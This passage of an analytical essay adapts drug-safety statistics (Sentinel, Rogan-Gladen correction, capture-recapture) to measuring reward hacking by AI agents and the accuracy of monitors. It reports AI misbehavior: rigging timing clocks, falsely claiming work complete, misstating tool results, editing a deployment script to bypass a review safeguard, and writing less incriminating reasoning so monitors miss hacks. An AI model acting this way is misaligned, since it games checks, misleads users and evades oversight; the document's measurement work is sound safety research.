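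The tasks differed too. AISI's had explicit limits, while Thaman's instructions contained only the problem, the input files and the required output. A model has more reason to write "this is faster" when no rule forbids the shortcut. Thaman's detection rules used logs of commands and file changes, so they could also catch the 28% of hacks that came without a rationale, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed.

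### Making honesty safe

Criminologists have tried to get more honest answers by removing the risk of answering honestly. In the randomized response technique, the interviewer asks a sensitive question and the respondent secretly flips a coin. The respondent always says yes if it lands heads and answers honestly if it lands tails. The interviewer can't tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but can estimate the overall rate. If 70 of 100 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin. The other 20 or so came from the roughly 50 people who had to answer honestly, so the estimated rate is 40%.

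A test of the technique in Seattle found no benefit. In Philadelphia, Paul Tracy and James Fox questioned people whose arrest records they already had. The technique reduced errors by about 74% among those with more than one arrest, but increased errors among those with only one.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward depends only on how honest and complete the confession is. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so the model should be able to admit a violation without being penalized. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line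 that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, though the first sentence did not have 12 words. In its confession, it wrote that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that checking one admitted fault is easier than finding every fault in an answer, so a grader can reward honest confessions fairly reliably. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer,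 which would be useful for cases like those of Opus 4.7.

OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior. This figure doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The 4.4% could also fall in a later version because the model misbehaved less, even if it was no more likely to confess to a violation.

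OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not train at large scale. It found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous. That is reassuring about deception, but a hack that the model doesn't recognize still goes uncounted. Many of the denials in AISI's study may have come from the same kind of confusion.

### Measuring each version's candor

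Confessions could add cases, including the lies of omission that Zhang found hard to detect. If an agent admitted when asked that it had skipped a code review, a person could check that part of the transcript. A developer could ask after every session without causing the fatigue that annual interviews can cause in human respondents, because a model normally doesn't remember earlier interviews.

The number of admissions is a poor measure of a trend, though, because developers can change the share of hacks that a model admits from one version to the next. Suppose the old version hacks in 200 of 10,000 sessions and admits 40% of the hacks, or 80. After confession training, the new version hacks in 120 of 10,000 sessions and admits 90%, or 108. Admissions rise by 35% while hacking falls by 40%. An analyst who knows both admission rates can divide each count by its rate to recover the true figures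 of 200 and 120, but she would also have to screen out false confessions. If the new version wrongly confessed in 1% of its clean sessions, that would add about 99 false confessions to the 108 real ones.

To measure candor, she needs hacks she knows about from another source, as the drug researchers had urine tests. She could compare test files before and after a run to catch agents that changed them against instructions, and use Thaman's logs to catch agents that read a forbidden folder. She could then ask each model version about the known cases in exactly the same words. If the developer keeps old versions available, she could question them again whenever the wording changes.

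This would take more known cases than AISI had. If a model admits half of 37 known hacks, the margin of error is ±16 points, so the true number of hacks in other sessions could be 1.5 to 2.9 times the number it admits. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 385 known hacks, or about 3,900 runs if the model attempts a hack in one of every ten runs.

The developer would also have to avoid penalizing admitted hacks in training. Otherwise the next version might learn to stop admitting them, and the count would fall even if hacking had not. Measuring how often each new version admits to known hacks would reveal this, provided that the known cases covered several kinds of hack. They need to because a model may admit to editing a test file but not to skipping a review, just as New York's arrestees were open about marijuana and much less so about cocaine.

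## Active surveillance with known exposure

Drug regulators can search millions of insurance bills for side effects, a method called active surveillance. A patient with a serious bleed usually goes to a hospital, which bills an insurer, and the bill records the bleed even if nobody suspected a drug or reported a side effect. AI developers could search their own logs for reward hacking in the same way, and those logs are far more detailed than medical bills.

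### How Sentinel gets a rate

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, for searching health records. The agency began with a pilot, Mini-Sentinel. The participating insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. For each query, the FDA chooses a drug, a side effect and a period. Every participant then runs the same program on its records and sends back totals. In June 2014, for example, Mini-Sentinel sent a query about bleeding to 15 of the participants.

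The records show when each patient was insured and which prescriptions they filled, so the program can add up the days patients spent on a drug (days at risk) and count the bleeds on those days. Dividing the bleeds by the days gives a rate.

Spontaneous reports can't give the rate of bleeding among people who took the drug, even when the regulator knows how many people took it, because the regulator doesn't know what share of bleeds were reported. Hospitals bill for treating a bleed whether or not doctors suspect the drug caused it, so billing records don't depend on anyone choosing to report it.

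Sentinel has gaps too. It misses uninsured people and bleeds too minor to need medical care, and hospitals sometimes enter the wrong billing code. Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* describes its data as a complement to clinical trials and side-effect reports.

### More reports, but fewer bleeds

Dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The FDA approved it in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for decades. Both drugs make bleeding more likely.

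In the months after the FDA approved dabigatran, it received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding with the drug, at a higher rate than for warfarin over the same period. Southworth, Reichman and Unger, three FDA officials, describe the episode in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013). News media asked whether the drug was less safe in ordinary use than in trials, and in December 2011 the FDA issued a warning about bleeding, according to NEJM Clinician.

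The officials then checked the reports against Mini-Sentinel data on new users of each drug from dabigatran's approval to the end of 2011. They found 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days at risk with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. By this measure, bleeds were less than half as frequent with dabigatran, even though it had more reports.

The officials called the reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting" (quoted in Journal Watch, 2013), which was plausible because warfarin's risks were already familiar. But they acknowledged that they had not adjusted for differences between the patients or reviewed detailed medical records. They had already begun two further studies that would adjust for those differences (MM+M, 2013).

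Randomized trials contradicted the query's result. NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administrations Mini-Sentinel* summarizes a pooled analysis of trials that compared the two drugs directly. Gastrointestinal bleeding was 41% more common with dabigatran (95% interval 28% to 55%). Trials are a good benchmark here because patients are assigned to a drug at random, so the two groups should be similar in age and health.

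### The Medicare study

The FDA then ran a much larger study using Medicare records, *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients Treated With Dabigatran* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015). The researchers selected people aged 65 or older with atrial fibrillation who started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and December 2012, and matched dabigatran users to warfarin users with similar characteristics. The matched groups included 134,414 patients with 37,587 person-years of follow-up, an average of about 100 days each.

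The results below are from the FDA (2014), with rates per 1,000 person-years. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a ratio above 1 means they occurred faster with dabigatran.

| | Dabigatran | Warfarin | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke caused by a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |
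| Major gastrointestinal bleeding | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
| Heart attack | 15.7 | 16.9 | 0.92 (0.78–1.08) |
| Death | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

So the first query had got the direction wrong for gastrointestinal bleeding, but the officials may still have been right about stimulated reporting. The large number of reports made dabigatran look much worse than warfarin for bleeding in general. The Medicare data don't support that, because the combined rate of the two kinds of bleeding was almost the same for both drugs, at 37.5 per 1,000 person-years for dabigatran and 36.1 for warfarin.

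### Why the first query was wrong

Chance is unlikely to explain the lower bleeding rate on dabigatran. The query included about 10,600 new users of the drug. If the program followed them for about 100 days each, as in the Medicare study, a rate of 1.6 per 100,000 days means about 17 bleeds. With so few bleeds, the true rate could have been from about 0.9 to 2.5 per 100,000 days, which is still below warfarin's 3.5.

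The likelier explanation is confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something else that affects the outcome. Older people bleed more on any blood thinner. If doctors gave the new drug mostly to younger, healthier patients, it would look safer than it was. In this invented example, the new drug causes 20% more bleeding at every age:

| | New drug: person-years | New drug: bleeds | Old drug: person-years | Old drug: bleeds |
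|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 8,000 | 96 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 75 and over | 2,000 | 96 | 8,000 | 320 |
| Total | 10,000 | 192 | 10,000 | 340 |

Among patients under 75, the rate is 12 per 1,000 person-years with the new drug and 10 with the old one. Among older patients, it is 48 with the new drug and 40 with the old one. Yet the overall rate is lower with the new drug, at 19.2 compared with 34, because most of the old drug's users are over 75. A bigger sample wouldn't correct this, since the added patients would have the same age imbalance.

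Age may also have affected the result in another way, because in the main trial of dabigatran, the drug's extra risk of gastrointestinal bleeding compared with warfarin grew with age. About a third of the dabigatran users in the first query were 65 or younger, whereas everyone in the Medicare study was at least 65. The first query could therefore have found a smaller extra risk even with perfect adjustment. The FDA suggested this age difference as a possible reason for the conflicting results, but was still investigating in 2014.

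Later evidence supports a role for age. In 2017 Alan Go and colleagues published a study of Sentinel data that matched about 25,000 new users of each drug. They found no significant overall difference in bleeding outside the skull, but older patients and those with kidney disease had more gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran.

### Making patients comparable

One precaution is to compare only people who have just started each drug. Patients who have taken warfarin for five years are mostly those who tolerate it well, because many who bled early have stopped. Comparing them with new users of dabigatran would make dabigatran look worse. Comparing drugs for the same condition also helps, because people with atrial fibrillation differ in many ways from people who need no blood thinner. The first query already included both precautions, so they weren't enough.

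Researchers also have to adjust for the differences that remain. In the invented example, they could calculate each drug's overall rate as if half its users were over 75. That gives 30 for the new drug and 25 for the old one, which recovers the true 20% difference.

Adjusting for dozens of characteristics this way would leave too few patients in each group, so Graham and colleagues used propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with a given age, medical history and other prescriptions would receive dabigatran instead of warfarin. If two patients both have a score of 0.3 and only one got dabigatran, the recorded characteristics don't explain why. Matching many such pairs makes the groups similar, on average, in the characteristics used to estimate the score.

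Statistical adjustment can't balance differences that aren't recorded. Insurance claims contain little information about diet, frailty or aspirin bought without a prescription, and the FDA warned that unmeasured differences might remain. Analysts can also reach different answers from similar records. Managed Healthcare Executive describes another Medicare study, published in November 2014, in which 9% of dabigatran users had major bleeding, compared with almost 6% of warfarin users. Like the FDA's study, it found that dabigatran caused more gastrointestinal bleeding and less bleeding inside the skull, but its result for major bleeding overall was much less favorable to dabigatran.

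For some side effects, researchers can compare how often events occur in the same person during exposed and unexposed time. This controls for anything stable about the person, such as genes or sex, even if nobody recorded it. In 2014, Katherine Yih and colleagues used this method with Mini-Sentinel data to study a bowel blockage in babies after rotavirus vaccination. They compared the three weeks after a dose with the following three weeks, and adjusted for age because a baby's risk changes quickly. With one vaccine, they found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses.

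This works best for a brief exposure with a quick effect. It would be a poor fit for the blood thinner dabigatran, because patients take it for years, grow older and sicker in the meantime, and often stop after a bleed.

### Replaying real conversations

Only AI developers have complete logs of how people use their models, so they can measure exposure exactly. But they still face confounding, because users choose different models for different tasks, as in Transluce's data.

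*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method called deployment simulation that avoids this problem. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. An unreleased model then writes the next response. A language model grades that response for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model to check their forecasts.

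The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

One of the 20 behaviors they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, presumably because training had rewarded the model for appearing to search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. These are the rates per 100,000 responses for calculator hacking and three related behaviors:

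| | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The real-use figures have a known denominator, unlike a list of incidents. The rate of calculator hacking roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Given the sample sizes, there were about 22 cases for GPT-5.2 and 246 for GPT-5.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The true increase was probably between twofold and fivefold.

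The model may not account for all of the increase. The GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March 2026, while the GPT-5.2 sample covers seven weeks in December and January. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models and changes in what users ask for may explain some of the week-to-week variation.

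### When the forecast failed

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall instead of a rise. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and requests were the same, so a perfect simulation should have reproduced the rate in real use. The rates differed, which showed that the simulated environment was at fault. They suspect that they had generated responses through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

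Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the models it studied. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were not significantly better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. They did better on behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, beating that assumption for 8 of 11.

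The method also can't measure very rare behavior. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, which would exclude many of the most serious incidents.

### The same task for two models

Replay is more useful for comparing two models than for forecasting exact rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. For each task, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra started from the same conversation and files. A monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

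The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's at level 3, the highest level either model reached. That is a fall of 53%, though with so few cases the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a safeguard allowed only code from a project's main branch to go live. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception for unreviewed code and then tried to deploy that code. Flags at levels 1 and 2, which included reward hacking, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

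Because both models got identical tasks, users' choices can't explain the difference, and propensity scores aren't needed to balance the tasks. Drug researchers can rarely compare treatments this way. They can't give a patient warfarin for a year, restore the patient to the same health and age, and then try dabigatran, and even randomized trials only make groups similar on average.

Replay also avoids some breaks in series. OpenAI had expanded its list of tracked misbehavior types from 6 to 11, so Astra's results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier system cards. But its monitor checked both models' new runs against the same list.

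Even on identical tasks, the two models may react differently to being tested, and one may be easier to monitor than the other. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

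OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning, which the monitor relied on. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, each model would have had about 90 serious cases. Such a large gap in detection is unlikely, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning. A smaller gap could still explain part of the improvement, especially for subtler behavior such as reward hacking.

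### Long agent sessions

An agent's behavior depends on its surroundings as well as the user's request. A session can include hundreds of commands that read files, change a database or contact a website. By the time of a replay, the website may have changed and the database may no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

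OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate tool responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 internal coding sessions. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the runs apart. In the later test of Astra, the rate was 42.6%.

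A simulated server can give a realistic response that the real server would not have given. If it grants a request that the real server would have refused, the model never faces the obstacle that might have led it to cheat. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

OpenAI could use only tasks whose files and conversation it could recover. Tasks that depend heavily on outside systems are probably underrepresented, though they give an agent more opportunities to misuse access. Each replay also covers only the model's final turn and starts from a different model's earlier work, so it misses cases where the tested model would have weakened a test early in a session and then relied on it for hours. Replays also can't show whether users would give a more capable model harder or riskier jobs.

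A randomized trial during a gradual release would fill most of these gaps. The developer could randomly assign users to the old or the new model for a few weeks and run the same monitor on all their sessions. The sessions would be real from start to finish, and users' choice of model would not distort the comparison. If serious flags were as common as in the Astra test, about 30,000 independent sessions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But real users would bear any harm, so replay should still come first.

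### What outsiders would need

Researchers without access to private logs can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. Their estimated rates were typically within a factor of three of those in real use, and the estimate for GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was close to the real rate. But a threefold error could easily hide a doubling from one model to the next. For the six behaviors most closely related to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Newer collections of coding sessions, such as SWE-chat, might work better if researchers can restore the code as it was at the time.

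To learn the rate in real use, outsiders need figures from the developer. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so it could count both the sessions and the flags. Here is what such a publication might contain, with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions covered | 40 million | 100 million |
| Monitor version | A | A |
| Sessions flagged | 60,000 | 120,000 |
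| Flags confirmed in a random sample of 1,000 | 700 | 900 |
| Estimated confirmed cases | 42,000 | 108,000 |
| Confirmed cases per 100,000 sessions | 105 | 108 |

The number of flags can double while flags per session fall by a fifth and the rate of confirmed cases, based on human review of a sample of flags, barely changes. An outsider who saw only the number of flags could wrongly conclude that reward hacking had become more common, and one who also saw flags per session could wrongly conclude that it had become less common.

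The developer should also state which sessions the figures cover. For example, OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations exclude its coding agent, Codex, so they can't show how often Codex cheats. The monitor version has to include the monitor's instructions and list of behaviors as well as the underlying model.

The Astra system card gives the number of tasks and flags, but not the number of serious flags that people confirmed. That count matters because monitors make mistakes. OpenAI says that only false alarms and artificial cases built to test the monitor have triggered its highest severity level.

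Finally, outsiders would need the figures broken down by type of task and length of session. They could then adjust for changes in how people use the models, as drug researchers adjust for age. If a new version handled twice as many long debugging sessions as the old one, they could compare the two versions on those sessions alone.

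## Testing the detector and estimating what it missed

A developer could run its monitor on a random sample of transcripts every month and still publish a false trend, because the monitor may get better or worse at recognizing hacks. Doctors face the same problem with blood tests that miss some infections and wrongly flag some healthy people. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such errors, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' work.

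### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Two numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real hacks that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged transcripts are a mixture of real hacks and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

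true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this invented example, models hack in 5% of sessions in both years, but the developer switches to a better monitor in year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Real hacks flagged (share of all sessions) | 2.50% | 4.00% |
| False alarms (share of all sessions) | 0.95% | 0.95% |
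| Flagged rate | 3.45% | 4.95% |
| Corrected rate | 5% | 5% |

The flagged rate rises by 43% although the models behave as before. The corrected rate is 5% both times. The correction estimates how many hacks the monitor missed but doesn't identify them.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

If models hack in only 0.5% of sessions, the year 2 monitor flags 1.4% of sessions, and about 71% of those flags are false alarms. Because most flags are false alarms, doubling the hack rate to 1% raises the flagged rate only to 1.79%.

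A small error in the assumed specificity can also look like a large change in behavior. If the hack rate stays at 0.5% but the specificity falls from 99% to 98.6%, the flagged rate again rises to 1.79%. An analyst who still uses 99% in the formula will conclude that the hack rate has doubled.

The simplest way to keep false alarms out of the count is to include only hacks that people have confirmed. The true rate is the confirmed rate divided by the monitor's sensitivity, and its specificity no longer matters. METR estimates that its staff can handle a monitor that flags about 5% of clean runs during an evaluation. With the same monitor, a developer with 100 million sessions would get about five million false alarms, so it could check only a random sample of the flags.

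### How precise the corrected rate is

Analysts estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labeled, and those estimates have margins of error. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A language model judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used a tenth of the human votes to correct its verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true result in 95% to 99% of trials.

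In the invented example, suppose the developer measured each monitor's sensitivity on 100 known hacks. The true sensitivity could then be 40% to 60% in year 1 and 72% to 88% in year 2. The corrected hack rate could be 4.2% to 6.3% in year 1 and 4.5% to 5.6% in year 2. The data would fit anything from a 20% fall to a 25% rise, and the developer could narrow that range only by testing the monitors on more known hacks, not by running them on more transcripts.

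The developer also needs labeled clean transcripts to measure specificity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labeling between hacks and clean transcripts. For the year 2 monitor, the rule gives about four clean transcripts per hack, because specificity matters so much when hacks are uncommon.

Small labeled sets can make the correction nearly useless for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to classify 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or not. In tests, the classifier recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper treats any flagged rate below 3.2% as zero, because false alarms alone could produce it. But three false alarms in 94 are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. If a monitor with the same test results flagged 5% of transcripts,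 the true hack rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5%.

The correction isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the same number of human labels. By their formula, the developer in the invented example would need nearly twice as many labels with the year 1 monitor as it would by having people read random transcripts, but about 40% fewer with the year 2 monitor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen formula with newer methods that use the human labels more efficiently, though these usually need labels from the model under test.

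### One monitor and two models

Measuring a monitor's accuracy once and applying the result to every model saves on expensive labels, but it is safe only if the monitor is equally accurate with all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the estimates can be when it is not.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying a single correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

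The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, any error in it has a large effect on the result. With a separate correction for each model, the interval contained the true difference but was too wide to be useful, running from Gemma being 64 points worse than Qwen to 53 points better.

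The same thing can happen with reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained the original model and the rule-trained versions on coding tasks that rewarded hacking, and all of them learned to hack. One monitor caught 86% of the original model's hacks but only 61% of the hacks by the rule-trained versions, mostly because the models hacked on different tasks and hacks were harder to catch on some tasks.

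An analyst who assumed 86% sensitivity for every model would understate hacking by the rule-trained versions by 29%. Task type explains most, but not all, of the gap, so she could reduce the error by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of task, and she should still check each model.

### Finding hacks to test the monitor on

METR built a public dataset called MALT partly because nobody had enough labeled transcripts to test monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Only 103 of the transcripts show a model reward hacking without being told to misbehave. The best monitor caught 87% of hacks while flagging 5% of clean runs. With about 100 hacks to test on, the margin of error for the 87% figure is about ±6.5 percentage points.

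The 87% may also be too high. METR's staff found the hacks by looking for strange scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from language models, and then reviewed each one. Hacks with ordinary scores and wording were less likely to get into the dataset, and they are probably harder for a monitor to recognize too.

Monitors also miss some hacks that people find obvious. In one run, an agent altered the clock that timed its code to make the code look 1,000 times faster. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

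Developers can plant more test cases, for example by instructing a model to misbehave. METR collected 1,505 transcripts in which models mostly followed instructions to sabotage their work or underperform. Many were easy to spot, and METR warns that they may be unrealistic. Instructing models to reward hack didn't work very well. A monitor that catches every obvious planted hack may still miss many real ones.

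Impossible tasks are a better source of known hacks. Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a hack, so researchers can identify hacks without a monitor. The model also chooses its own way to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues tested their monitors on hacks like these. But models may cheat differently on tasks they could solve honestly.

None of these sources covers hacks that nobody has thought to look for. Experts have to find those by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. Suppose the year 2 monitor reads 10,000 transcripts and catches 400 of the 500 hacks. If experts read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts, they will find about 10 of the missed hacks. From 10 cases, they could conclude only that the monitor's sensitivity was between about 70% and 90%. If hacks were a fifth as common, the experts would find about two and learn very little.

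The monitor's suspicion scores may be a poor way to choose which of these transcripts to read, because METR found that monitors rarely give scores between the two extremes.

MALT shows why unflagged transcripts matter. METR presumes that 8,229 of its transcripts are clean although nobody fully reviewed them, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of natural hacks in the dataset, though some of the mislabeled transcripts would contain other kinds of misbehavior.

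### What share of vaccine reactions gets reported

Reporting systems also have a sensitivity. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, compared the American system that collects voluntary reports of reactions to vaccines with a more thorough search of the electronic health records of several large health organizations. They divided the reports per million doses by the cases per million doses found in the records.

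The system received reports of between 13% and 27% of cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, after six of the seven vaccines, and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Miller and colleagues suggest that a campaign to encourage reporting during the pandemic may explain the difference. The system received reports of only 13% of cases after the seasonal flu vaccine, so it would have received nearly six times as many reports per dose for the pandemic vaccine even if both vaccines caused anaphylaxis equally often.

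The share also depends on who is reporting. Guillain-Barré syndrome is a nerve disorder that can follow some vaccinations. After the pandemic vaccine, the system captured about 55% of the expected cases among young men in the US military, which has its own reporting policy, but 15% among civilian men of the same age. The military figure comes from five reports, so the true gap could be much smaller.

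Even the thorough search can find too few cases to give a reliable estimate of what was missed. Miller and colleagues estimate that 64% of Guillain-Barré cases after a vaccine against human papillomavirus reached the reporting system. But the health records contained only one case in 2.8 million doses. Allowing for chance, the true share could have been anywhere from about 12% to 100%.

Earlier studies found that the system captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A single sensitivity figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the system misses the events that are easiest to overlook. The same is true of a monitor that catches nearly every rigged test but few misleading summaries.

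### Capture-recapture

In 2001, researchers estimated that the vaccine reporting system had captured 47% of bowel blockages after a rotavirus vaccine. They used capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists.

*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains capture-recapture with an example about fish. Suppose you catch 100 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish you catch have marks, you probably marked about a fifth of the fish in the pond, so it holds about 500.

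With two monitors reading the same transcripts, the calculation is:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose the first monitor finds 60 confirmed hacks, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second monitor caught half of the first one's hacks, so it presumably caught half of all hacks, which makes the total 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they found 80 different hacks, which leaves about 20 that neither found. The margin of error on the total is about ±15, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

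Using several incomplete logs to estimate how many events they all missed requires the analyst to tell when two records describe the same event. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this method on AI agents' logs. In one setting, matching records by exact identifiers produced 95% intervals that contained the true total 95% of the time. Matching them by what the action did reduced this to 40%, because different actions can have the same effect. Transcripts have identifiers, so whole sessions are easy to match, but individual hacks within a long session are harder.

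The other main assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that a hack on the first list is no more likely than any other hack to be on the second. This is much harder to believe for two monitors.

### The argument over modern slavery in the UK

Victims of modern slavery are often afraid to come forward or still under someone's control, so an ordinary crime survey would miss most of them. In 2013, British authorities had records of 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, charities, the police and National Crime Agency, other government bodies, and the public. He used the overlaps between the lists to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims, including those no one had reported.

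With more than two lists, an analyst can allow for some dependence between them. For example, local authorities refer victims to the police, so their lists overlapped more than they would by chance. But Silverman had to decide which pairs of lists to treat as linked, and to assume that the link between two lists did not depend on whether a person was on a third.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested one such procedure on 10,000 artificial datasets in which the number of unrecorded victims was 8,432. The average estimate was 12,193, and the 95% intervals contained the true number only 39% of the time. The main problem was that the procedure used the data to choose which links between lists to include, then calculated the interval as if they had been chosen in advance. Including a link for every pair of lists fixed the intervals,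 but on the real data it gave a range of about 6,000 to 21,000.

Another standard way of choosing the links, which also included three-way links, gave a total of 5,552, with an interval that did not overlap Silverman's. Whitehead and colleagues saw no good reason to prefer either answer. They compared the method to an "inflating machine" and suggested tracking the number of recorded victims instead, allowing for known changes in detection.

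Silverman had called his findings tentative from the start. In Silverman (2019), *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, he acknowledged that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers and developed a method that was more stable on the datasets he tried. In 2020 he wrote in the Office for National Statistics' *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* that the original work "was always tentative".

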